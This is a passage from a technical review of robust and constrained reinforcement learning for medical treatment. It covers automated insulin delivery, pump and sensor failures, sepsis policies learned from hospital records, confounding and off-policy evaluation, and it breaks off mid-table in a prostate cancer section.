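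Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, argue that policies trained to perform well on average can overlook rare catastrophes. Their driving policy, for intersections without traffic lights, maximises the CVaR of its return, and a runtime filter then corrects unsafe actions. *DRO-EDL-MPC* (2025) instead limits the highest CVaR over a set of possible distributions, but it plans each movement with an optimiser rather than reinforcement learning.

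Even CVaR is a poor measure of very rare crashes unless it covers only a tiny share of trips. If one trip in a million ends in a crash, the worst 5 per cent of trips contains one crash per 50,000, and the rest may just be slow. A regulator would learn more from a separate count of serious crashes, broken down by road condition and fault, with the number of trips each count is based on.

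## Insulin delivery: a changing patient and an ageing device

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they need injections or a pump. In automated insulin delivery, a computer program controls the pump. Both the patient and the equipment can change within days, and it is often hard to tell from glucose readings alone which has changed.

### The loop and its delay

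A sensor under the skin estimates glucose, a controller chooses a dose, and a pump pushes insulin through a short tube into the tissue under the skin. Tandem Diabetes Care, a US manufacturer, sells a controller called Control-IQ+ that adjusts insulin every five minutes based on a glucose forecast.

Insulin given this way takes about 60 minutes to reach its peak effect (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*). A controller that acts every five minutes therefore sets about a dozen more doses before the first one peaks. If it used only the current glucose reading, it would keep adding insulin to correct a high that earlier doses would have corrected anyway.

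*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) uses a compact model of this delay:

$$\dot G=-p_1(G-G_b)-GX+D,\qquad \dot X=-p_2X+p_3(I-I_b),\qquad \dot I=-n(I-I_b)+a$$

G is glucose, I is insulin in the blood, D is glucose arriving from food, and a is the insulin dose. G_b and I_b are resting levels, and the other letters are constants that differ between patients. A dose raises I, which gradually raises X, and only X lowers glucose. The sensor does not measure X, so two patients with the same reading can be heading for very different glucose levels.

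*Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* ranks low glucose as the greatest short-term risk. Low glucose can cause confusion, seizures and unconsciousness, while moderately high glucose does most of its damage over years. The pump can't remove insulin, so after too large a dose the controller can only stop delivery and wait while the patient eats something sugary. Stopping is safe only for a while, because a patient who gets no insulin for hours can develop diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood.

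### Three kinds of limit

Clinicians usually aim to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) at least 70 per cent of the time, and below 70 less than 4 per cent of the time, or about 58 minutes a day. With two limits on dosing added, the constraints of an RCMDP could be

$$\max_{p\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E^{\pi}_{p}\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\{G_t<70\}\Big]\le 0.04,\qquad 0\le a_t\le a_{\max},\qquad \sum_{j\ge 0}w_j\,a_{t-j}\le B$$

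The indicator 𝟏 equals 1 when glucose is below 70 and 0 otherwise. The set 𝒫 contains the dynamics of every patient and every equipment condition that the system has to handle. The weight w_j is the share of a dose still active j steps later, so the last sum is the total insulin still active in the body, called the *insulin on board*. B is the maximum allowed insulin on board.

The pump's software can check the dose cap and the insulin on board before every dose, but the time glucose spends below 70 mg/dL also depends on the patient. Caps alone can be loose. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 3 units every five minutes and a change of at most 0.75 units between doses. Their virtual patients used about 46 units a day, which these caps would let the pump deliver in under an hour and a half. The limit on changes also applies when the dose is falling. After a 3-unit dose, the pump would have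 to give 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75 units before it could stop, which adds another 4.5 units. A limit on insulin on board would prevent the build-up, and exempting reductions from the limit on changes would let the pump stop at once.

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat glucose control as a CMDP in which a policy recommends extra insulin doses and meals on top of a fixed background dose. Its observations include the insulin on board. The cost uses glucose predicted over the next two hours, so it includes delayed effects, and it rises if the policy exceeds daily caps or intervenes too often. To evaluate the results, they use a standard risk index:

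$$r=10\,\big[1.509\,\big((\ln G)^{1.084}-5.381\big)\big]^2$$

This is zero at about 112 mg/dL and about 22 at both 50 and 250 mg/dL. Glucose 20 mg/dL below the target range therefore counts as much as glucose 70 mg/dL above it.

### How the patient changes

*Insulin sensitivity* is how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose. It differs between people and changes within one person over time. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, adolescents were about twice as sensitive as the patients with stable glucose, so the same dose could lower their glucose much further. Illness usually reduces sensitivity, so the patient needs more insulin, but these higher doses become dangerously large as the patient recovers.

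Meals raise glucose faster than insulin delivered under the skin can lower it, so most systems still rely on users to estimate their carbohydrates and request a dose. High-fat meals need more insulin, and meals followed by aerobic exercise need less, but the right adjustment varies from person to person, as Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues (2024) note in *Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises*.

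Exercise makes muscles take up more glucose. *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes* points out that exercise after a meal is especially difficult because the system has to handle the glucose rise from the food and the extra uptake by muscles at the same time. A patient who takes a full dose of insulin with lunch and then decides to cycle home still has insulin from that dose active in the body.

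### When the sensor is wrong or silent

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notice *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* covers certain FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors that read lower than the true glucose. These false low readings can lead people to skip insulin or eat carbohydrates they don't need. By 7 January 2026, the manufacturer, Abbott, had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault.

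When glucose readings are lost, the controller has to estimate them. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes a software defect that made the pump fill in glucose trends incorrectly across a gap in the readings if glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap. The error could cause the pump to deliver too much or too little insulin. Tandem told users to turn off automatic control and let the pump follow its programmed rates.

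### Insulin that never arrives

The infusion set is the tubing and small cannula that carry insulin into the body. It can kink, clog, leak or come loose, and *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* adds that scarred or swollen tissue can delay insulin even when the set works. Patients usually replace a set every two or three days, but *Does the Type of Cannula Matter?* cites a study in which 27 per cent of participants wore one for longer. Some newer sets are meant to last longer, and Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared* describes one designed for up to seven days of use.

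A blocked infusion set resembles a dead motor in a robot, because the controller orders a dose and the patient receives none of it. Glucose rises, so the controller orders more. Suppose a patient normally needs 1 unit an hour, and each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL. The set is blocked for three hours, and the controller orders 1, 2 and then 3 units. If it is programmed with insulin wearing off evenly over four hours, it calculates by the end that a little over 4 units are still active, although none of the 6 units reached the patient.

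Once the patient fits a new set, the result depends on how the controller uses this false record:

- If it relies on the insulin on board, it expects glucose to fall by about 170 mg/dL and holds back. The patient's glucose stays high for longer.
- If it has instead learned that the patient is resistant to insulin, it may order too much. With an estimate of 20 mg/dL per unit, it gives 4 units to bring glucose from 200 down to 120. The true effect is 160, so glucose falls to 40.

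The patient may also have injected insulin by hand, which the controller doesn't count. If a kink clears by itself, insulin trapped behind it can enter the body at once. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* warns of the same false record when a patient takes off a running pump, because the algorithm counts the lost insulin as delivered. It advises suspending the pump if the patient will take it off for more than 15 minutes.

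While the infusion set is blocked, the patient spends little or no time below 70 mg/dL. A blocked set would therefore easily satisfy a limit on low glucose alone, even though ketoacidosis may be developing. The RCMDP also needs a limit on prolonged high glucose, and its uncertainty set must include both the blockage and the return of flow.

Illness is easy to confuse with a blockage because both keep glucose high despite extra insulin. An ill patient may need more insulin, but a blocked infusion set needs replacing. The absence of an alarm does not rule out a blockage. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Current Tubeless Pumps* reports that most pumps are slow to detect blockages at low delivery rates, and that one tubeless pump gave no alarm at 0.1 units an hour.

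### A leak inside the pump

In 2026, Insulet recalled certain Omnipod 5 Pods, disposable insulin pumps that stick to the skin. According to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* notice, a small tear in the internal tubing could let insulin leak inside the Pod. Some users got an alarm, but others might not. Glucose could then rise and fail to respond as expected to more insulin, and this might eventually trigger an alert that automatic delivery was restricted. By 17 April, Insulet had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the defect.

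The FDA's recall database lists 49 affected lots and attributes the tears to damage during manufacturing. Replacing a Pod therefore gave no protection if the new one came from an affected lot, and the FDA warned that using several affected Pods in a row increased the risk. An uncertainty set in which every replacement restores normal flow would exclude this case.

A pump can also fail in the opposite direction. Newsroom America (2026) reported an FDA notice about Tandem Mobi pumps that raised blockage alarms when nothing was blocked and suspended insulin until the user responded. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October 2026. The two injury counts show that both internal leaks and false blockage alarms can cause serious harm, but not which defect was more dangerous, because they don't account for how many people used the devices or for how long.

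### Safe for one virtual patient, unsafe for the next

Researchers mostly test learned controllers on virtual patients. The best-known simulator, UVA/Padova, has 300 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, who differ in traits such as insulin sensitivity and how fast the stomach empties, according to *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026). Many studies use a small subset of these patients or a related simulator.

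Kwon and colleagues built their own simulator on the UVA/Padova models. They trained eight constrained reinforcement-learning algorithms, each on a single patient per age group and type of diabetes, then tested the policies on nine others. For seven of the algorithms, time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. With Constrained Policy Optimization, for example, it fell from 87.3 to 76.7 per cent, and the risk index rose from 4.1 to 5.7. The training targets were more than 80 per cent of time in range and a risk index below 5, and none of the seven met either target on the new patients. The eighth algorithm performed badly on every patient.

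This is clear evidence that a limit learned on one patient may not transfer to others. It provides little evidence about robust training, because Kwon and colleagues trained each policy on only one patient and did not compare these policies with ones trained on a varied group or against a worst case.

Their remedy is a *shield*, a program that checks doses before the patient receives them. It fits a glucose forecast to the patient's recent data and penalises doses that it predicts will take glucose below 80 mg/dL within two hours. The true limit is 70, and the extra 10 mg/dL allows for forecasting errors. In type 1 diabetes, the shield raised time in range by 3 to 8 points for six of the algorithms and made almost no difference for the other two. The gains of 13 to 14 points in the paper's abstract are for two of the algorithms in type 2 diabetes with a pump. A simpler shield with fixed rules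 often made glucose control worse, because large corrections caused lows, which led to extra meals and then new highs.

Kwon and colleagues prove that a permitted dose keeps glucose above 70 with at least the probability that the forecast overestimates glucose by no more than the margin. But the implemented shield makes risky doses less likely rather than forbidding them. It also stops checking forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80, to avoid overreacting to noise, so the original policy is in charge when glucose is already near or below 70.

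### The average patient and the worst patients

Kwon and colleagues report only averages over patients, so their results don't show whether the most vulnerable patients stayed within a limit. Zhang and colleagues report results for those patients too. Their controller uses *model predictive control*, which simulates many dose sequences, applies the first dose of the best one and plans again. They tested it on 10 virtual adults and adolescents in Simglucose, an implementation of the UVA/Padova model, with three random seeds.

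| Condition | Time in range, average | Time below 70, average | Time below 70, worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 77.6% | 3.8% | 11.0% |
| Noisy sensor | 77.6% | 6.8% | 30.5% |
| 5% of readings missing | 72.3% | 9.2% | 37.4% |
| Doses one step late | 72.7% | 8.6% | 34.0% |
| Noisy doses | 72.6% | 10.3% | 24.0% |
| Unannounced 90 g meal | 63.8% | 6.9% | 20.6% |

The controller meets the 4 per cent limit only on average and only under normal conditions. Even then, the worst fifth of patients spend about 2.6 hours a day below 70. With one reading in 20 missing, they spend about nine hours a day below 70. Sensor noise leaves the average time in range unchanged but almost triples the time below 70 for the worst fifth. In a larger group of 30 virtual patients, the average under normal conditions was 4.4 per cent, which is above the limit.

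Zhang and colleagues designed the controller to give extra weight to the worst simulated outcomes, much like a CVaR objective. With this weighting, the worst fifth spent 11.0 per cent of the time with low blood glucose, compared with 18.4 per cent when the controller planned only for the average outcome. When a reinforcement-learning policy suggested doses to the planner, the worst fifth's time with low blood glucose fell to 6.7 per cent, while the average rose slightly to 4.0 per cent.

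They also tested a constrained reinforcement-learning policy under the same dose caps. Patients spent 74.9 per cent of the time in range and 4.8 per cent low, rising to 10.1 per cent low for the worst fifth of patients. Both figures for time low exceeded the limit. The planner did somewhat better, but its average results did not differ significantly from the policy's. The paper gives the planner's figure for the worst fifth as 7.3 per cent in this comparison and 11.0 per cent elsewhere, so the gap between the two methods for these patients is uncertain.

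The dose caps changed every dose that the planner proposed, by 1.67 units on average. Patients received 46 units a day, or only about 0.16 units per dose on average, so the caps affected the treatment far more than a safety check normally should. When Zhang and colleagues set the caps according to each patient's insulin sensitivity, the share of altered doses fell to 72 per cent and the average time spent with low blood glucose fell to 3.2 per cent.

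Other researchers use *offline* reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded doses and readings to avoid trial and error on patients. *GUIDE* (2026) reports promising results from three such algorithms, but notes that most reinforcement-learning methods for glucose control have been developed and tested in the UVA/Padova simulator.

### Trials with people

Human trials of learned dosing are few and small. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes a trial of the dosing system RL-DITR in 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Their mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), and none had severe hypoglycaemia. The trial had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the algorithm and how much from hospital care.

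Jafar and colleagues tested reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and exercise in type 1 diabetes. The participants injected insulin several times a day and entered their meals and exercise in an app. The algorithm adjusted its recommendations between injections rather than controlling a pump every few minutes. The trial's registry entry on Syfrah lists a target of 15 people.

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) found only seven randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin dosing. In one, six adults used a neural-network controller called AIDANET for a week. Without announcing meals, they spent 67.7 per cent of the time with their glucose in range and 1.6 per cent with it low. But the network was a compact copy of an existing control algorithm, and 99 per cent of its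 small doses were within 0.032 units of the original's. The trial is therefore evidence that a network can imitate a trusted controller on a small device, but not evidence that reinforcement learning can discover a safe one. The 1.6 per cent is also an average over six people, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so one of them could have spent over 5 per cent of the time with low glucose.

### Time limits in an approved system

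Approved systems use simple rules to catch problems that their controllers can't diagnose. *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart in the Medtronic 670G* lists the conditions that make this pump leave automatic mode:

- Glucose stays above 300 mg/dL for an hour, or above 250 for three hours.
- Automatic delivery stays at its maximum for more than four hours, followed by 1.5 hours at a safe background rate.
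- Automatic delivery stays at its minimum for more than 2.5 hours, followed by the same 1.5 hours.

The study compared two insulins and counted 1,194 exits from automatic mode, including 359 for high glucose and 194 for staying at maximum delivery too long. It also recorded 29 blockages.

Unlike a limit on expected cost, these rules need no model of the patient, and an engineer can check them directly. They respond when insulin isn't having the expected effect, whether because of illness or a blocked infusion set. But they only end automatic control. In manual mode, the pump still sends its programmed dose through the same set, so a patient with a blockage remains at risk until someone replaces the set.

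### What virtual patients leave out

Zhang and colleagues removed sensor readings at random, but real sensors can also stop reporting for hours or drift steadily in one direction. Their tests also did not include a blocked infusion set. Kwon and colleagues varied the patients but not the condition of the pump, and they warn that unannounced meals and acute stress could invalidate their shield's forecasts.

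Exercise often needs a separate model. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* adds one, using meal records from 20 adults aged 27 to 45 who had taken part in trials of automated insulin delivery. Their supervised exercise was 45 minutes of aerobic activity two hours after lunch. Such data are of little use for modelling a child's football match or a night shift.

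A blocked infusion set would be fairly easy to add to the simulator, which could record ordered and absorbed insulin separately, hold absorption at zero for several hours, and then restore it without correcting the controller's record. The test should continue for several hours after flow returns, because that is when the false record could cause low blood glucose.

The number of virtual patients matters too. If one person in 20 has an unusually dangerous response to insulin, a random sample of 10 has a 60 per cent chance of including no such person. A controller could then keep all 10 within the limit and still fail for 5 per cent of its users.

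## Hospital treatment advice learned from past records

Researchers can test an insulin controller on virtual patients before anyone wears it. Most hospital treatments have no simulator that doctors would trust as much, and nobody may give critically ill people experimental doses just to see what happens. Developers therefore use offline reinforcement learning to learn a policy from the records of past patients. The policy usually only gives advice, and a clinician decides what the patient receives.

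### Sepsis treatment as a decision process

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues and organs. In septic shock, blood pressure stays too low even after the patient receives fluids, so doctors add vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment leaves the organs without enough blood, but excess fluid can build up in the lungs. Doctors disagree about the right balance, so the records contain different treatments for similar patients.

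Researchers usually divide a hospital stay into blocks of one to four hours. The state includes vital signs, laboratory results and age, and the action is the amount of fluid and vasopressor for the next block. The reward is survival, or an improvement in a measure of organ damage such as the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which runs from 0 to 24. The transition dynamics are unknown, and the records show only what followed the treatments doctors chose.

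The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, published in 2018. They used the records of about 96,000 US patients and sorted the possible states into 750 groups and the doses into 25 combinations. They gave each treatment an average return between −100 and +100, based on whether patients were alive after 90 days, and then solved the resulting MDP. They estimated that the learned policy did better than the doctors, and mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's advice.

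The second finding is weaker than it seems, because doctors give extreme doses mostly to patients who are doing badly. Patients whose doses were far from any moderate recommendation will therefore tend to die more often, even if the recommendation is no better than the doctors' choice.

Criticism began within months with Jeter (2019), *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The original team answered its reviewers and critics in *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Later work has questioned the evaluation method, the four-hour blocks and the lack of explicit safety limits. When a fall in blood pressure and the vasopressor given in response occur in the same block, they share one row of data, so an algorithm cannot determine which came first. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement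 Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) studies how block length affects the results.

### How the next hospital differs

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), shows how much hospitals vary. It covers 14,453 patients at 232 US hospitals who were already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. Doctors added vasopressin as a second drug for nearly half of the patients at a Boston hospital, but for only 20 and 24 per cent of those in two other databases. Between 28 and 43 per cent of patients in the external databases died in hospital.

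A change in practice can alter the dynamics even if patients' bodies respond as before. Suppose a hospital starts giving antibiotics an hour sooner. If the model doesn't include antibiotics, the same vasopressor dose in the same recorded state now leads to better outcomes, so p has changed. Developers can drop the older records, but that leaves them with less data. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied a Korean stroke registry with 129,033 patients and kept only the 44,894 admitted after a 2018 change in treatment guidelines.

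Measurements also differ between databases. In OVISS, 57 per cent of the patients in one database were on a ventilator when shock began, compared with 1 per cent in another. A gap that wide is probably due partly to differences in how ventilation is recorded. Such differences are an observation fault for a policy that takes ventilation as an input.

Missing data are a further problem because patients' health affects which data are missing. Kalimouttou and colleagues filled gaps with the last known value, so a patient whose lactate nobody rechecked appears stable. In Rhee's registry, about 80 per cent of records lacked the 24-hour severity score used in the reward, so their reward for that step defaulted to zero. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) deals with sepsis patients who leave early, because an analysis that drops them may leave out many patients whose treatment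 worked.

Moving a model to another department is even harder. *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examined the AI Clinician in emergency departments. Pivotal moments in sepsis care occur there, but the data may be inadequate for a model from intensive care.

An uncertainty set can cover some of these shifts. With records from several hospitals, developers can fit a separate dynamics model to each hospital and require the policy to stay within its cost limit under every model.

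### Causes that the records leave out

Doctors also act on things that nobody records, such as mottled skin or a family's wishes. An unrecorded factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome is called an unobserved confounder, and it can make a good treatment look harmful.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, and doctors can see this but don't record it. The doctors give a drug to 80 per cent of the severely ill patients and 20 per cent of the others.

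| Mortality | Mildly ill | Severely ill | If everyone were treated this way | In the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 10% | 40% | 25% | 34% |
| Without it | 20% | 50% | 35% | 26% |

The drug lowers mortality by 10 points in both groups, but in the records it appears to raise mortality by 8 points, because most of the patients who received it were severely ill. More data would not correct this error, since with 5,000 patients on each treatment, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 34 per cent figure is already only about 1.3 points either way and excludes the true 25 per cent.

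A larger uncertainty set built from the same records does not help either, because here they point the wrong way. Suppose the hospital's limit on mortality is 30 per cent, and the set allows both recorded rates to be wrong by up to ρ points. The worst-case mortality is then 34 + ρ with the drug and 26 + ρ without it:

- If ρ is 4 or less, withholding the drug appears feasible, though it would really lead to 35 per cent mortality.
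- If ρ is above 4, no policy is feasible, although giving everyone the drug would meet the limit.

At ρ = 9 the set finally contains the true rates, but the calculation still ranks the drug second. No value of ρ gives the right advice, because raising ρ expands the set equally around two estimates that are in the wrong order.

Sensitivity analysis instead builds the set from an assumption about unrecorded factors. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the analyst bounds how strongly these factors can influence treatment and outcome, and gets a range of possible values for the policy. In the example, the odds of receiving the drug are 4 to 1 for a severely ill patient, 1 to 4 for a mildly ill one, and even overall. If the analyst assumes that unrecorded factors can change the odds by up to a factor of four, the records are consistent with mortality of 21 to 59 per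 cent with the drug and 16 to 54 per cent without it.

Each range contains the true value, but the ranges overlap so much that the records cannot show which treatment is better. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) looks for the policy with the best worst-case outcome over such ranges. In this example, its method would still withhold the drug, since 54 is below 59. To find out which treatment is better, the hospital needs a trial or a record of what the doctors saw.

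The bound has to come from outside the data. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) suggests a way to choose it, and tests this in a sepsis simulator with the patient's diabetes hidden. The method measures how strongly each recorded vital sign affects what happens next, and assumes that diabetes matters no more than the strongest of them, with an optional scaling factor. This is a sensible starting point, but a hidden cause can be stronger than any recorded one.

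### A policy that learned to give up

Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, describe a confounder in patient records. When a dying patient moves to comfort care, doctors withdraw vasopressors. The database has no label for that decision, so the records show very sick patients receiving less treatment, and a model can learn to recommend the same.

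Ren and Liao trained two models on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. One imitates doctors and takes their earlier doses as an input. The other leaves out earlier doses, gives more weight to unusual treatment decisions, and learns a critic. Ren and Liao then changed only the lactate values in test records. High lactate is a warning sign in shock, and guidelines recommend using it to guide treatment.

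As lactate rose, the imitation model's recommended treatment fell by about 15 per cent before rising part of the way back, while the other model's rose by about 10 per cent. Yet the imitation model scored better on both standard measures, with a prediction error of 0.010 against 0.074 and a slightly higher estimated value, so a hospital using these scores to choose between the two would have picked the wrong one.

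The test does not prove that comfort care was the cause, because there are no labels to check against. The measure also combined fluids and vasopressors, so it does not show which fell, although the abstract attributes the drop to vasopressors. Ren and Liao repeated two other tests on MIMIC-IV with similar results, but that database comes from the same Boston hospital, so these results are weak evidence about other hospitals.

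### Judging a policy that nobody has followed

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would have performed, using records of patients treated under the doctors' own policy. The simplest approach is to find patients whose doctors did what the new policy recommends. If doctors match it with probability 0.7 at each of ten steps, 0.7¹⁰ or 2.8 per cent of records match throughout, which leaves about 280 out of 10,000.

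If a fifth of those 280 patients died, the 95 per cent confidence interval for mortality runs from about 15 to 25 per cent, so an improvement of two or three percentage points would be too small to detect. Longer treatment makes the estimate less precise because fewer records match. Three days in four-hour blocks has 18 steps, which leaves 16 matching records. With hourly decisions over five days, even 97 per cent agreement per hour leaves only 2.6 per cent of records.

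Importance sampling also uses partial matches, if the new policy sometimes chooses at random. It gives each record i a weight:

$$w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_iG_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here b is the estimated probability that doctors choose the action, and G_i is the total reward in the record. The effective sample size, n_eff, is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give an equally precise estimate. In Rhee's stroke data it was about 94 of 44,894 patients (0.21 per cent), even though each patient had only two decision steps. Doctors chose the most common of the six treatments 35 times as often as the rarest, so a few unusual records received most of the weight.

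*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) avoids these weights by training a critic for the new policy to satisfy Q(s,a) ≈ r + γQ(s′,π(s′)) on the recorded steps. It can use every record, but must extrapolate the outcomes of actions that doctors rarely take. A third option is to run the policy in a simulator learned from the records, but the results then include the simulator's errors. *EHR-MPC* (2026), a sepsis planner built on such a simulator, concludes that importance sampling and simulation are each insufficient alone, but that agreement between them is stronger evidence.

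Some researchers estimate the policy's value with the critic used to train it. These estimates are too high because training favours actions whose value the critic overestimates. In about 450 of Rhee's training runs, the critic's estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from FQE.

### When the reward contains the bias

Rhee's main result concerns a bias that even FQE does not detect. The policy chose drugs to prevent further clots after a stroke, and the reward depended mostly on disability three months later. That disability depends on the stroke's initial severity as well as how well the treatment worked. Since doctors treat severe strokes differently, the effects of severity can appear as treatment effects in the estimated value.

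Rhee therefore trained a separate model to predict disability from the patient's condition before treatment, and subtracted its prediction from the reward.

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0069 | 0.048 |
| With a penalty for early deterioration | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Standard, baseline prognosis removed | 0.0033 | 0.13 |
| With the penalty, baseline prognosis removed from both parts | 0.0025 | 0.29 |

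The apparently strong result in the second row disappears after the correction. Even before the correction it was small, since one point on the seven-level disability scale is worth about 0.17. The correction may also remove part of a genuine effect, up to 27 per cent of it by Rhee's estimate, but this is too little to explain the whole drop.

The result in the second row had an *E-value* of 18.4. The E-value measures how strongly an unobserved confounder would have to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome to explain a result away. A value this high would normally be very reassuring, but the E-value does not test for bias inside the reward. Rhee proposes a six-step checklist that covers FQE, the amount of matching data, confounding in both the treatment and the reward, comparison with methods other than reinforcement learning, and stability across subgroups. Three highly cited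 papers, including the AI Clinician's, do not report the first step.

### Why the worst case is uncertain too

A worst-case limit requires an estimate for every hospital or patient group in the uncertainty set, which divides the few matching records further. If the 280 records come equally from ten hospitals, each has 28. If true mortality under the policy is 20 per cent at every hospital, the highest of the ten estimates will still be about 32 per cent on average because of chance, and a safe policy will appear to break a 25 per cent limit.

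Past records can also understate risk. A hospital whose 28 matching patients all survived could still have a mortality of about 10 per cent, and a group with no matching records has no estimate. If developers compare many policies on the same records, the policy that scores best is likely to have benefited from luck. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, designed a pipeline for offline learning because earlier work often used methods that can produce overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations.

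Confidence intervals for each group can allow for this noise, but wide intervals may leave no feasible policy.

### Limits on what the policy may recommend

The simplest limit, as with insulin pumps, is on the dose or how fast it may change. For sepsis, hospitals need a minimum dose as well as a maximum, because the imitator in Ren and Liao's study recommended too little. The minimum should not apply to patients in comfort care.

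A second approach keeps the policy close to what doctors do. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) limits the policy to the treatments that clinicians most often choose for similar patients. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data. Both make the policy easier to evaluate, but neither prevents it from copying a harmful treatment pattern that is common in the records.

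Other limits apply to the patient's predicted condition. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a cost when certain clinical measures, mainly lactate, cross a threshold. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, combine this kind of limit with one on straying from the data. Their method, OGSRL, solves a CMDP with three costs:

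- oxygen saturation below 92 per cent
- urine output below 0.5 ml per kg of body weight an hour, a sign of failing kidneys
- time in combinations of patient state and treatment that the records do not cover

A classifier called the guardian detects the third. It checks states as well as actions, because a series of ordinary doses can still lead to a condition few recorded patients had.

Yan and colleagues tested OGSRL on 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. They estimated the dynamics from similar recorded patients and optimised the policy with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO).

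| Policy | Agreement with doctors | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | – | 6.3% |
| CQL | 79% | 4.9% |
| CQL with guardian | 91% | 5.5% |
| Model-based CPO | Almost none | No estimate |
| Model-based CPO with guardian (OGSRL) | 55% | 1.4% |

The guardian clearly matters for the model-based method, which otherwise starts to recommend treatments that doctors never use. The limits on oxygen and urine output also reduced the predicted time in unsafe states. But the reported 78 per cent cut in mortality was estimated from past records, and of the policies in the table that have an estimate, the one with the lowest mortality departs furthest from the doctors' decisions. If the 55 per cent agreement applied independently to each of the 18 blocks in three days, fewer than one of the 18,923 stays would match OGSRL's advice throughout.

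The reward, 1 divided by the SOFA score, is also questionable because it rises far more when patients who are nearly well improve than when those in most danger do. An improvement from 2 to 1 raises it by 0.5, while an improvement from 12 to 8 raises it by about 0.04.

OGSRL's safety theorem covers errors in the estimated dynamics that shrink with more data, but not confounding or use at another hospital, because the method has no uncertainty set. Staying close to the records could even preserve the comfort-care pattern, which is well represented in them.

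The clinician is the last safeguard and can reject the advice. The limit then applies to the policy and clinician together, so meeting it depends partly on when clinicians trust the software. They make treatment safer when they overrule bad advice, but less safe when bad advice leads them to change a good dose. Veeva lists a simulation experiment that measures how doctors change fluid and vasopressor doses after seeing suggestions from a hypothetical AI.

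### Robust treatment where a simulator exists

For prostate cancer, by contrast, researchers have a model of how the tumour responds to one drug, abiraterone. Treatment kills drug-sensitive cells but leaves resistant ones to grow without competition. Doctors in one trial therefore paused the drug when a blood marker, PSA, fell below half its starting value, and resumed it when PSA returned to that value. Under this rule, called AT50, the median time before the cancer progressed was more than twice as long as under continuous treatment, but only 17 patients followed it.

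In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained policies in a simulator fitted to 32 patients. All policies had to treat at the first visit and whenever measured PSA was at or above its starting value. For robust training, they drew 32 pairs of values for cell growth and competition. Each month, an opponent could choose the most harmful pair or leave the choice to chance.

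The table gives the average months without progression for 1,000 virtual patients. The figures in brackets are the share of patients whose cancer progressed more than three months sooner than under continuous treatment.

| Policy | Nominal model | Opponent chooses every month |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous treatment | 15.8 | 12.7 |
| AT50 | 29.6 (28%) | 11.7 (65%) |
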